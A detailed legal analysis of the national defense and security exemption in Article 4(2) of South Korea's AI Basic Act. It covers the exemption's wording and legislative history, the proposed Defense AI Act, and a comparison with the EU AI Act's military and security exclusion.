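# The national defense and security exemption in South Korea's AI Basic Act

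## What does the exemption say, and which AI does it take out of the law?

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Some writers call it the AI Framework Act, after its formal English title, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, combining 19 bills, according to the OECD's register entry on the law, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act applies to companies, public bodies and individuals across most of the economy, and to foreign firms whose AI affects the Korean market. Article 4(2), the national defense and security exemption, excludes certain military and security AI from the entire Act.

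The Act aims both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, according to Article 1 in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from a research center at Georgetown University. Much of the text is industrial policy. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, draws up an AI master plan every three years, and other articles provide for training data, data centers, regional clusters and help for start-ups. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from an American technology think tank, calls South Korea the first country to combine strategy, promotion and regulation in a single AI statute.

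The binding duties are mostly in Articles 31 to 36 and apply to AI business operators. An operator is a company, organization, individual or government agency that does business connected with the AI industry, either by developing and providing AI or by offering products or services built on a developer's AI. The Act separately defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and users have no duties under these articles. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide, places users entirely outside the regulatory scope. An army that buys a system from a contractor looks much more like a user than an operator.

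Under Article 31, which covers transparency, operators offering generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. They must also label generated output and make realistic synthetic images, sound or video clearly recognizable as AI-made. Article 32 covers the safety of very large models. The Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that fills in details the Act leaves open, sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) of training. To be covered, a model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect basic rights widely. Its operator must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to MSIT.

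Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, meaning systems in fields listed in the Act, such as health care or loan assessment, that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Operators must check beforehand whether their system is high-impact. If it is, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight, and records kept for five years. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that under Article 35, operators need only "endeavor" to assess effects on basic rights, though public agencies must give priority to assessed products when they buy.

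Under Article 40, MSIT can investigate suspected breaches, inspect premises, demand data and order corrections. Article 43 caps administrative fines at 30 million won, about $21,000. Operators that breach the high-impact duties are fined only if they also ignore a corrective order, as Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a study from Korean digital rights groups. MSIT is holding back most investigations and fines for at least the first year, with an exception for grave cases such as loss of life or human rights violations.

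### The wording of Article 4(2)

Article 4 is headed "Scope of application" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version (2026). Its first paragraph extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The second paragraph is the exemption, and English accounts of it differ.

Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, a news report on the bill from December 2024, describes AI "developed or used for defense or national security purposes". Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, a lawyers' guide, says "developed and used exclusively for national defense or security purposes". Future of Privacy Forum says "developed and deployed exclusively". All three add that a presidential decree will define or designate the AI in question. These are paraphrases of the Korean, so they can't settle a fine point of grammar, but the differences between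 them affect which AI is exempt in real cases.

Without the word "exclusively" ("solely" in other accounts), the exemption could cover any AI with some defense use, including the office software on a general's laptop. The newspaper omits the word, but both legal guides include it, and they describe the law as enacted rather than a bill in committee, so exclusivity can fairly be treated as part of the rule. Dual-use AI, which serves civilian as well as military or security purposes, therefore stays inside the Act, at least in principle.

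The choice between "and" and "or" is harder. On the "and" reading, AI is exempt only if it is both developed and used solely for defense. On the "or" reading, either is enough, so a model first developed as a civilian product could qualify once the army runs a version that nobody else uses. More awkwardly, a surveillance system built solely for the army might stay exempt after the army hands it to the police, since its development was military even if its present use is not. On the "and" reading, the Act would apply to that system from the day of the transfer.

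The exemption uses the phrase "defense or national security", but neither term is among the eleven entries in ITIF's table of the Act's key definitions. Defense is the easier term to bound, since it usually involves the armed forces. National security can include espionage, terrorism, cyberattacks and border control, and several civilian agencies work on those. Under Article 4(2), the exemption also depends on an AI system's purpose. A system does not qualify simply because a soldier or an intelligence officer operates it, and a civilian ministry's system could qualify if its only purpose were national security.

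The AI must also be designated by a presidential decree, because its purpose alone does not exempt it. The government can issue or amend a decree without a vote in the National Assembly. A short, specific list could keep the exemption narrow and leave all other military AI under the Act. The decree could equally make the exemption broad, as one lawmaker feared when the bill was in committee.

AI that meets both conditions is exempt from the entire Act, including the parts unrelated to penalties. Those parts include Article 3's principle that affected persons should be able to get a meaningful explanation of an AI decision, and the provisions that let them file reports and complaints. Read literally, the exemption also excludes this AI from the Act's promotional chapters, though this seems to have little practical effect. The National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates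 AI policy under the Act, has a subcommittee for defense and security, so the government can still plan for military AI through the Act's own institutions.

### The missing piece: the decree's definition

The Enforcement Decree came into force on the same day as the Act. Its definition of exempt AI ought to decide most real cases, but the main English-language guides do not reproduce it. Shin & Kim describe the decree's rules on transparency, very large models, high-impact AI and the local representatives that some foreign firms must appoint. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, covers similar topics. Neither identifies which AI, tasks or agencies the decree exempts, or who decides in doubtful cases. Both are written for companies selling AI in Korea, which may explain the gap.

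The government has since amended the decree. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment of 14 July covers public procurement, support for groups with poor access to AI, and help for start-ups. These changes belong to the part of the law that promotes AI.

The form of the definition matters as much as its length. A decree that listed tasks, such as targeting or signals analysis, would require someone to compare each system with the list. A decree that listed agencies could exempt nearly everything those agencies do, subject to the Act's purpose test. If the decree let a minister or an agency head designate individual systems, the body using the AI would also decide whether the law applied to it. An operator unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask MSIT for a ruling. Shin & Kim describe that procedure in some detail but mention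 no equivalent for exempt AI.

### Four systems

A targeting system that a contractor builds only for the South Korean army meets the purpose test on every reading of Article 4(2), since both its development and its use are military. The decree must also cover it, and it would be strange for a defense exemption to leave out targeting. The case gets complicated only if the contractor puts the same image-recognition software into another product, such as farm drones. The shared software then no longer has an exclusively military purpose, though the weapon still does. The published renderings of Article 4(2) contain no rule for separating a system from its components.

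A commercial language model that the army also uses is not exempt. Its developer built it for the general public and still sells it to them, so the model fails the exclusivity test and the developer keeps its duties under the Act. The answer is less clear for a copy of the model that the developer adapts with military data and installs on a closed army network. If "developed or used" is the correct translation, the copy is arguably exempt even though the original is not. If "developed and used" is correct, the answer depends on whether adapting a model counts as developing a new one, which the translations don't specify.

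Suppose the National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Korea's main intelligence agency, uses an AI system to look for foreign spies in intercepted communications. This is a national security purpose in any ordinary sense, so the system can be exempt if that is its only use. If the NIS regularly gave the results to prosecutors for ordinary criminal cases, the system would have a second purpose, and Article 4(2) does not specify how much incidental use would end the exemption. An agency that turned the system on domestic politicians would probably still describe this as security work, and the exemption's wording provides no independent check on that description.

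The Act covers a facial recognition system that detectives use to identify robbery suspects. Its list of high-impact fields includes the analysis of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests. Legislators would have had no reason to list this if they thought ordinary policing was national security. The system is still covered if it also serves counterterrorism, because its purpose is not exclusively security. A separate system that only a counterterrorism unit used would be a borderline case, and its status would depend on the decree's definition.

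AI systems covered by the Act may still face little regulation. Chang and colleagues report that the Korean police are developing intelligent CCTV, crime prediction and automated tracking. They also find it unclear whether biometric analysis counts as high-impact when it is used for purposes other than criminal investigation and arrest. The Act may therefore cover the use of such analysis to watch a crowd in which nobody is yet a suspect, but not impose the heavier duties that apply to high-impact AI.

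### What would the Act have required of military AI?

The exemption in Article 4(2) changes less than the phrase "exempt from the AI Basic Act" suggests.

Future of Privacy Forum observes that the AI Basic Act, unlike the EU's law, does not prohibit any AI practice. The exemption therefore lifts no bans, and an autonomous weapon would have been lawful under the Act with or without the exemption.

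Most weapons would not have counted as high-impact AI either. The list in CSET's translation names ten fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport and student assessment, but not combat or intelligence gathering. Only a presidential decree can add a field. Under Article 33, the contractor behind the targeting system would have had to check the list and would have found that nothing on it fitted. However lethal the system, Article 34 would then not have required a risk management plan or human oversight.

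Some military and intelligence AI would have matched the list. Likely examples are a diagnostic tool in a military hospital, facial recognition for the military police, or software that decides whether a conscript is fit to serve (the list includes government decisions that affect the public, such as verifying qualifications). The exempt status of these systems is also the least certain, because a diagnostic tool in an army hospital does much the same job as one in a civilian hospital. The exemption may therefore not cover the systems most likely to face heavy duties without it.

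The definition of an operator further limits what the exemption takes out of the law. Without the exemption, the army, as a buyer, would generally have been a user with no duties. Its contractor would have been an operator, but many of the contractor's obligations would have been to the army, its customer, and few to the people affected by the AI. A state body can be an operator too. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act as covering public bodies that develop, provide or use AI "in a business-related context", but an intelligence agency writing software for its own analysts does not obviously fit that description. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds "scant detail" in the statute on which entities in the supply chain each requirement binds.

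Without the exemption, the transparency requirements would have been a light burden for most systems. A contractor supplying the NIS with a generative tool for summarizing reports could have met the notice requirement with a line in the manual. The decree also waives notice and labeling, in whole or in part, when an operator uses AI only for its own internal business. But if a military unit counted as an operator and made fake videos to mislead an enemy, Article 31 would have required it to mark them clearly as fakes, which would have defeated their purpose. Article 32 would have mattered only for a model above the 10^26 threshold, and a commercial developer of such a model must already give MSIT a risk assessment for its civilian version.

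Secrecy is a better practical argument for some kind of carve-out. Under the decree, an operator of high-impact AI must post the main points of its risk management plan at its premises or on its website, along with the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system. Shin & Kim mention that operators may withhold trade secrets, but they mention no such allowance for military secrets. It would be hard to justify publishing these details for an intelligence agency's facial recognition system. But an exception to the posting rule would have solved this problem without exempting the system from the whole Act.

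The exemption removes outside scrutiny. Without it, MSIT could have investigated a defense contractor suspected of breaching whatever duties applied, and inspected its records on site. The grace period might not have protected the contractor, because it makes exceptions for loss of life and human rights violations, which military and intelligence AI is liable to cause. Commentators disagree about how much this scrutiny would have achieved. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the draft decree of September 2025, calls the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic", while ITIF argues that the high-impact rules burden firms with excessive paperwork. An arms manufacturer is unlikely to be troubled by a fine of 30 million won, but it might be troubled by an inspector asking to see how a system selects its targets, if some duty applied to that system.

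The exemption also affects how the government could regulate AI weapons later. Without Article 4(2), a president who wanted human oversight of AI weapons could add combat to the high-impact list by decree, and Article 34 would then apply to the weapons' suppliers. With the exemption, that addition would not affect any weapon that the decree also designates as exempt, so the president would have to narrow the exempt class as well. The president can make both changes without the consent of the National Assembly.

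## Why was the exemption written in, and has the promised separate law arrived?

South Korean lawmakers had been discussing a general AI law since the previous parliamentary term. By September 2024, members of the new National Assembly had submitted ten AI bills (The Korea Times, 2024). The two main parties disagreed largely about how to treat companies. The People Power Party, then in government, mostly wanted to promote the AI industry, while the Democratic Party, then in opposition, put more weight on safety, ethical principles and trust.

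The number of bills eventually reached 19, and the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee replaced them with a single "alternative bill" of its own. Its review subcommittee approved the AI Basic Act in November 2024. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* described the parties as close to agreement at that point. The exemption was in the alternative bill by 17 December, when a second committee debated it.

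It is unclear whether the exemption came from one of the 19 bills or the science committee added it while merging them. The committee did add other provisions. Park Jun-tae, a People Power Party lawmaker, complained on 17 December that the alternative bill gave MSIT investigation powers that were not in the original text, Asia Business Daily reported. He did not make the same complaint about the exemption, but this is only weak evidence that an original bill contained it, because he was objecting to a new burden on business and had little reason to protest against an exemption from one.

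### Who asked for it?

The Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, a digital rights group, says the NIS asked for the exemption. Jinbonet co-published the study by Chang and colleagues, which lists the clause among the Act's controversial features. The group campaigned for a stricter law and followed the bills closely, so it may well know who lobbied for what. But it also opposes the clause, and its claim alone isn't enough to establish that the NIS requested it.

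The wording makes Jinbonet's claim somewhat plausible. The Defense Ministry would have needed an exemption only for defense. The words "national security" are useful mainly to agencies outside the armed forces, most importantly the NIS. But the drafters could simply have borrowed a stock phrase from other legislation. The minister who defended the clause in December 2024 named no agency that had requested it, at least in Asia Business Daily's report of the debate.

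The Ministry of Science and ICT did not emphasize the exemption either. *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), its announcement on the day the Act passed, does not include the exemption in its headline points, which cover new institutions, support for industry, and rules for high-impact and generative AI.

### The debate of 17 December 2024

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee checks the legal form and wording of other committees' bills before the whole Assembly votes. When it took up the AI bill on 17 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol's science minister, Yoo Sang-im, defended a clause that let the president decide by decree which military and security AI the law would exempt. The Assembly had overturned Yoon's 3 December declaration of martial law within hours and had impeached him on 14 December.

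Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected that leaving the definition to a decree "means broadly excluding everything". Someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during what he called the insurrection, and he asked whether exempt AI could be used for the same purpose. He also asked whether the drafters had considered any other legal protection in such a situation. Asia Business Daily does not report whether the tracking involved AI, but Kim's concern was what a government could do with a power it had defined for itself.

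As a remedy, Kim proposed treating defense AI as high-impact AI, which would have given suppliers of military systems the same duties as suppliers of medical AI. This was a far larger change than the committee normally makes to another committee's bill.

Yoo replied that the AI Basic Act should go ahead as a basic law. "If necessary, new legislation should be enacted for defense-related matters," he said. When Kim raised the high-impact list, the minister answered similarly that later bills should deal with subjects that need their own rules.

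In South Korea, a basic law usually sets general principles for a field and leaves the details to other statutes. That is a good reason to keep detailed rules on missiles out of the AI Basic Act, but it does little to justify exempting missiles from the Act's general principles. Health care and nuclear power also have their own statutes, yet both are on the Act's high-impact list.

Another exchange in the same session makes the minister's argument look even weaker. A culture ministry official wanted the bill to require disclosure of generative AI's training data. Kim Hyun, also of the Democratic Party, answered that this was unnecessary because other laws with special provisions already take precedence over the Act. If so, a later defense law could have overridden the Act wherever military needs differed, even without an exemption. The exemption freed the military and its suppliers from the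 Act before such a law was in place.

The wish to pass the Act quickly probably explains more. Members of the Judiciary Committee disagreed about the Act's scope but agreed that it should pass quickly, and The Korea Times had reported fears that delay would hurt the country's competitiveness. Writing rules for military AI would have required negotiating with the Defense Ministry, and probably with the Assembly's defense committee. The Assembly passed the Act nine days after the debate.

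The official reason on record for the exemption is about the order in which the Assembly should pass laws. That reason gets weaker the longer the Assembly takes to pass the second law. According to Asia Business Daily, Yoo did not cite secrecy or military necessity, the usual arguments for exempting weapons from civilian law, though they may have mattered in private.

The minister's promise was also limited. He said that new legislation should follow "if necessary", and he set no date. He spoke of defense, although the clause he was defending also exempts national security AI.

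Kim's Democratic Party was in opposition when he gave his warning, but it won the presidency in June 2025 and now holds the power he warned about. Its government issued the Enforcement Decree that took effect in January 2026.

### The Defense AI Act

On 27 January 2026, five days after the AI Basic Act took effect, 33 lawmakers from both main parties submitted a bill tentatively called the Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence. According to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026), the sponsors say the bill is needed because the AI Basic Act excludes defense, leaving no separate legal basis for systematically regulating how the military develops, operates and safely manages AI.

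The bill's lead sponsors are Yu Yong-weon of the People Power Party and Boo Seung-chan of the Democratic Party. According to a Yonhap news agency report in Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026), the bill would require the government to draw up and carry out a basic plan for military AI every three years. A new committee would decide the main policies, supported by a policy center and a research institute. The bill covers AI systems from early research through deployment and subsequent management.

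Much of this resembles the parts of the AI Basic Act that build institutions and promote AI. The Act also has a three-year plan, a national committee and a research institute for AI safety. It is much less clear whether the bill has any equivalent of the Act's binding duties on operators. Boo said the bill "provides a foundational framework rather than focusing on regulation" and keeps principles and accountability to a minimum. Yu stressed stable use and sustainable development.

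The published summaries mention safe and responsible use as an aim, but not a requirement for human approval before a weapon fires, inspections by a body outside the military, penalties, or a complaint process for people harmed by a system. News summaries are short, so the bill may contain some of these, but a sponsor has advertised it as light on regulation, so it probably imposes few duties. Kim Yong-min had asked for defense AI to carry the same obligations as high-impact civilian AI, and nothing in the sponsors' descriptions goes that far.

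Even if the bill passed, Article 4(2) would still exempt military AI from the AI Basic Act unless the Assembly amended it too. A contractor's duties would then depend on the new law, so the strength of its safeguards matters more than whether it passes.

### Has the Assembly passed it?

There was little visible progress in the first months. On 14 April 2026 the Assembly's National Defense Committee approved a batch of military bills, including one to support defense semiconductors. The Ministry of National Defense's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026) describes the main ones and does not mention an AI bill. The semiconductor bill is a useful comparison because it too provides for a basic plan, a promotion committee and research support. The committee was evidently willing to approve that type of law for a military technology.

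The Defense Ministry began promoting a separate law more publicly on 2 September, when it presented a program that combined a Defense AI Act with data, infrastructure and "sovereign AI", meaning AI that the country builds and controls itself (Oh Dong-ryong, *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*, Newspim, 2026). Six days later, the National AI Strategy Committee promised to support the law's rapid enactment and the development of an AI model specialized for defense (Park Jong-jin, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*, Electronic Times, 2026).

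On 7 October the ministry said in its report for the annual parliamentary audit that it was seeking to have the bill lawmakers submitted in January enacted by the end of 2026. It said the bill was meant to make military AI safe and reliable while the armed forces develop and use it systematically. Lee Jong-yoon (2026) describes the report in detail in the Financial News article *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정*.

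The military's AI program has moved ahead without the law, according to the same report. The ministry has already created a defense AI planning bureau and an assistant minister's post. It planned to open five centers in October where the armed forces and private companies could work on military data in secure zones: one for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two for the army, one for the navy and marines, and one for the air force. It aimed to finish widening private access by December. The government's draft defense budget for 2027 is 73.3 trillion won, 8.2% more than in 2026, and spending on new equipment such as drones would rise faster.

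The promised law has not been enacted. The bill has sponsors in both main parties, the ministry's support and a target date. On 6 November the government still described defense and security as a gap in the law, and no vote to enact the bill appears to have followed by early December. The bill could still pass if the ministry misses its deadline, since the current Assembly sits until May 2028 and bills normally lapse only at the end of a term. But the AI Basic Act has applied to civilian AI since January, while exempt military AI has been covered by neither that act nor a separate AI law.

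### Defense in the national AI plan

The exemption has not kept military AI out of the government's plans under the Act. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), or Republic of Korea AI Action Plan, also serves as the national AI master plan for 2026 to 2028. The tenth of its twelve strategic fields is to make the country a strong military power through AI. The plan lists this goal alongside fields such as computing infrastructure, AI talent, regulatory reform and the use of AI in industry and public services, without indicating that defense is legally separate.

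Officials were preparing the military part before the Act took effect. In November 2025, then defense minister Ahn Gyu-back chaired a review of defense AI policy with about 30 officials, including the vice chiefs of staff of each service and the head of the strategy committee's defense and security subcommittee. The Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) records the meeting.

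After the government announced the plan on 25 February 2026, the strategy committee made its first field visit to Hanwha Aerospace, an arms manufacturer. The subject was how private firms could help create demand for AI weapons, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds defense AX meeting at Hanwha Aerospace*. ("AX" is the Korean government's shorthand for transformation through AI.)

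The strategy committee already deals with military AI when the subject is investment, data or procurement, so it could probably contribute something useful on safety too. This counts against one possible defense of the exemption, that military AI is too different from civilian AI for a civilian body to be involved. A government can still consistently plan for a technology it has exempted from regulation, as governments often do with weapons.

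### The framework of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 the strategy committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation in response to a sharp rise in AI bills. In the roughly 29 months to 19 October, lawmakers and the government had proposed 477 new laws or amendments that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's entire four-year term. Kim Dong-won (2026) gives these figures in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, a ZDNet Korea report.

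The general rule is to avoid new AI laws. If the AI Basic Act or another existing law can address a problem, ministries should amend that law or adjust the regulations under it. For companies, the committee wants clearer standards rather than additional duties. Ministries may quickly pursue new legislation if AI misuse threatens life, physical safety or basic rights and existing law is inadequate.

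Defense and national security are an explicit exception. Under the framework, ministries should consider a separate law first for these areas because the AI Basic Act does not apply to them. Filling this gap is one of the framework's four main principles, along with building other legislation around the AI Basic Act, giving businesses predictability and responding quickly to harm. The committee also allowed for separate laws in areas such as AI data centers, where it thinks speed matters for competitiveness.

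The exception removes an obstacle to the Defense AI Act. Under the general rule, a ministry proposing a new AI statute would have to explain why an amendment was not enough. The Defense Ministry can answer that while Article 4(2) stands, amending any other part of the AI Basic Act would not make it apply to exempt systems. Amending Article 4(2) itself would also close the gap, arguably more simply, but the framework states a preference for a separate law.

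It also records the government's acceptance that the gap exists. In 2024 Yoo Sang-im spoke of legislation "if necessary", and the strategy committee now treats it as necessary. But the framework cannot force the Assembly to act. It is a standard for ministries to apply when they write or revise laws, and the committee says it will check whether they follow it. In Kim Dong-won's account, the framework sets no minimum safeguards that a defense law must contain.

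### Is there a law for intelligence AI?

The Defense AI Act would fill only part of the gap if it covers only defense. Every published description of the January bill concerns military research, military operations or a plan for military AI. None mentions the NIS, a civilian spy agency that answers to the president, and a law that the Defense Ministry promotes for its own sector would not naturally extend to it. The bill could plausibly cover military intelligence units, since they belong to the armed forces.

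The November framework names national security alongside defense, so the government has accepted, at least in principle, that both need attention. Accounts of the framework mention no draft law on intelligence AI, no ministry responsible for writing one and no deadline. Lawmakers could extend the defense bill or write a second one, but a second bill would probably start well behind the first.

Other reforms may address part of Kim Yong-min's worry about tracking lawmakers. The Defense Ministry's October report includes a reorganization of military intelligence agencies and an amendment that would give soldiers a legal basis for refusing unlawful orders. The ministry presents the right to refuse as a way to prevent another illegal declaration of martial law. It would also let an officer lawfully refuse to track a politician, which is a safeguard whatever software the unit uses. The right would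 protect less if an automated system did the tracking and few people needed to receive an order. Because it would apply only to soldiers, it would not protect anyone from misuse by the NIS.

Nobody has yet proposed a replacement law for the agency that, according to Jinbonet, requested the exemption.

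## How does it compare with the EU AI Act's military and security exclusion?

The EU AI Act, a June 2024 regulation that applies in every member state, excludes military and national security AI, and the EU has no general law on military AI. South Korea made much the same choice six months later. But the EU clause is longer and more careful than Article 4(2) of the AI Basic Act, and the main reason for the EU exclusion does not apply to South Korea.

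### What Article 2(3) excludes

The EU exclusion has three parts, which appear in full in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. First, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security. Second, it does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Third, it does not apply to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU solely for those purposes, such as when a European army buys intelligence analysis from an American firm that runs the software in the United States.

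All three parts apply whatever type of entity is involved. A private contractor that runs surveillance for a spy agency is outside the Act to the same extent as the agency. However, a defense ministry that used AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs would have trouble calling that a military purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that whether the exclusion applies depends on the system's purpose or use.

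The words "where and in so far" let the Act treat one system differently in different uses. Recital 24, a passage in the Act's preamble that Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces, goes through the main cases:

- If the police borrow a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the police must make sure the system complies.
- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the company must comply.
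- If an army takes a civilian product and uses it for military purposes, modified or not, that use is outside the Act.

The Commission's examples reconcile the last two rules, which seem to conflict. A company that offers live facial recognition to both police forces and security agencies has to meet the Act's requirements as the provider, but an intelligence agency that uses the technology to gather intelligence doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements.

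The EU Act settles two questions that the published versions of the Korean exemption leave open. A surveillance system built for the army comes under the EU Act once the police use it. A commercial language model adapted for a closed army network is outside the Act in that use, whether or not adapting a model counts as developing one.

The second question does not arise under the EU text, which does not mention development, although earlier drafts did. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quotes the Commission's original proposal, which excluded AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a later Council draft that added national security. This wording is very close to some English versions of Article 4(2) of the Korean act. There is no sign that the Korean drafters copied it, but their text has the same ambiguity,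 which the EU had already removed.

The EU solution also has a weakness: most of the detail is in recital 24, and recitals guide how a law is read but don't create obligations. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius complains that the Act "does not explicitly address" dual-use systems. That is a fair description of the articles, though recital 24 does address dual-use systems.

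The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, did not change the military and security exclusion. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrites paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13, but does not amend paragraph 3. It does change the rules that excluded systems are exempt from, since it adds new bans and postpones other duties.

### Could South Korea use the EU's reasons?

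Recital 24 justifies the national security exclusion mainly by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It adds that security work has special operational needs and that national rules already govern it. For military AI, the recital cites the same article and the special character of European defense policy. It also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI involved in lethal force.

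The treaty argument concerns who may regulate military and security AI, and leaves open whether anyone should. The 27 national parliaments remain free to regulate the AI that the EU Act leaves out. South Korea has no equivalent division of powers. The National Assembly legislates for the army and the NIS as well as for hospitals and banks, so it was not leaving the matter to another legislature when it exempted defense and security AI.

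A better comparison for South Korea is therefore a single member state. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) describe the Netherlands, where a 2017 statute sets requirements for the quality of the intelligence service's data and the trustworthiness of its algorithmic models. They suggest that these may match some of the EU Act's requirements, in which case Dutch citizens lose fairly little protection through the exclusion. They are much more worried about member states whose intelligence services have a questionable record. South Korea has general laws on its military and intelligence services but has not yet passed a law on their AI.

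The argument from international law also applies to South Korea, which is a party to the Geneva Conventions. Its forces must distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whether or not they use AI. But international humanitarian law doesn't stop a state from adding rules for its own weapons, and Constantino and van der Linden have little confidence in its enforcement, which they write comes years later, if at all, and does not help the victims. International humanitarian law also offers little protection to someone in Seoul whose messages the NIS is reading in peacetime. Recital 24 uses the argument from international law only for military AI, so the argument could support only the defense half of the Korean exemption.

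Of the EU's grounds for its exclusion, operational needs apply most readily to South Korea, whose intelligence agencies need secrecy as much as French ones do. But as with the posting rule for high-impact AI, secrecy is a better reason for narrow exceptions than for a complete exemption.

In 2024, the Korean science minister justified the exemption by saying that defense could have its own legislation later. This resembles the recital's point about national rules, except that the recital refers to rules already in force.

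### The two laws compared

| | AI Basic Act, Article 4(2) | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | Solely defense or national security; accounts differ on whether development, use or both must qualify | Sale, putting into service or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes |
| Who draws the line | The president, by decree | Regulators and courts applying the Act, with the EU's Court of Justice having the last word |
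| Dual-use AI | Covered in principle | The seller is covered; military and security uses are not |
| Policing | Covered, with counterterrorism a borderline case | Covered, including work against threats to public security |
| What exempt AI escapes | Transparency, safety and high-impact duties | Similar duties, and all the Act's bans |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won, about $21,000 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, for breaking a ban |

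The Korean exemption is potentially narrower in one respect. In the EU, a system that meets the purpose test is automatically outside the Act, and an agency can decide that its own software qualifies without telling anybody. In South Korea, a system that meets the purpose test is exempt only if the decree also covers it, so purely military AI can remain subject to the law, which is impossible under the EU text.

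However, the Korean government writes the decree, while no European government can rewrite Article 2(3) on its own. The EU's Court of Justice has also defined national security, so a European agency that stretched the term would have to argue against an existing definition. It covers preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilize a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. The court has held that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it, as the Commission's guidelines note.

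The EU's rules also define policing more clearly than Korea's do. The EU Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and under the guidelines, the Act applies to Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. The Korean Act covers ordinary policing only by implication and does not specify where policing ends.

Suppose, again, that an army passes a surveillance system to the police. Under the EU Act, the police would be a "deployer", meaning any person or body that uses an AI system in its work, and deployers have duties. The AI Basic Act places no duties on users. If the army wrote the software itself and the police only ran it, the Act might apply to the system without giving anyone a clear duty. This problem would remain even if the decree defined the exemption perfectly.

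### What do the bans add?

The EU Act originally prohibited eight practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring (rating people by their behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment) and predicting crimes from personality profiles alone. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the Omnibus added bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material, both of which apply from 2 December 2026.

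None of these bans applies to an excluded system, but some would hardly have affected a spy agency anyway. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, and the ban on live facial recognition in public covers only law enforcement. Others have no such limits. They prohibit collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database and sorting people by biometric data to infer their politics or religion, both of which an intelligence service might well want to do. The EU exclusion therefore removes substantial protection. The Korean exemption does not have this effect, because the AI Basic Act would not have prohibited the NIS from doing either.

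The two exemptions have nearly the same effect on weapons, because none of the ten bans is about targeting or the use of force. Exempting a missile's guidance software, for example, lifts no prohibition under either law.

The EU's protection is also less complete in practice than in the text of the law. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI, the rough equivalent of Korea's high-impact AI, to December 2027 for systems in listed fields and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the exclusion mainly exempts a system from the bans and the transparency rules. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the bans carry large fines, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action a year after the bans took effect. South Korea's high-impact duties are already in force, although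 MSIT is holding off on most fines.

### Does the EU exclusion break EU law?

In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues that the EU AI Act's exclusion is arguably broader than the Court of Justice's case law allows. The court has long read security exceptions strictly, she writes, citing *Commission v Poland*. Her main authority is *La Quadrature du Net*, a ruling of 6 October 2020 on national laws that made telecom companies retain their customers' data. On her reading, the court confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, so EU law applies once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not make that distinction, because it covers public and private bodies alike.

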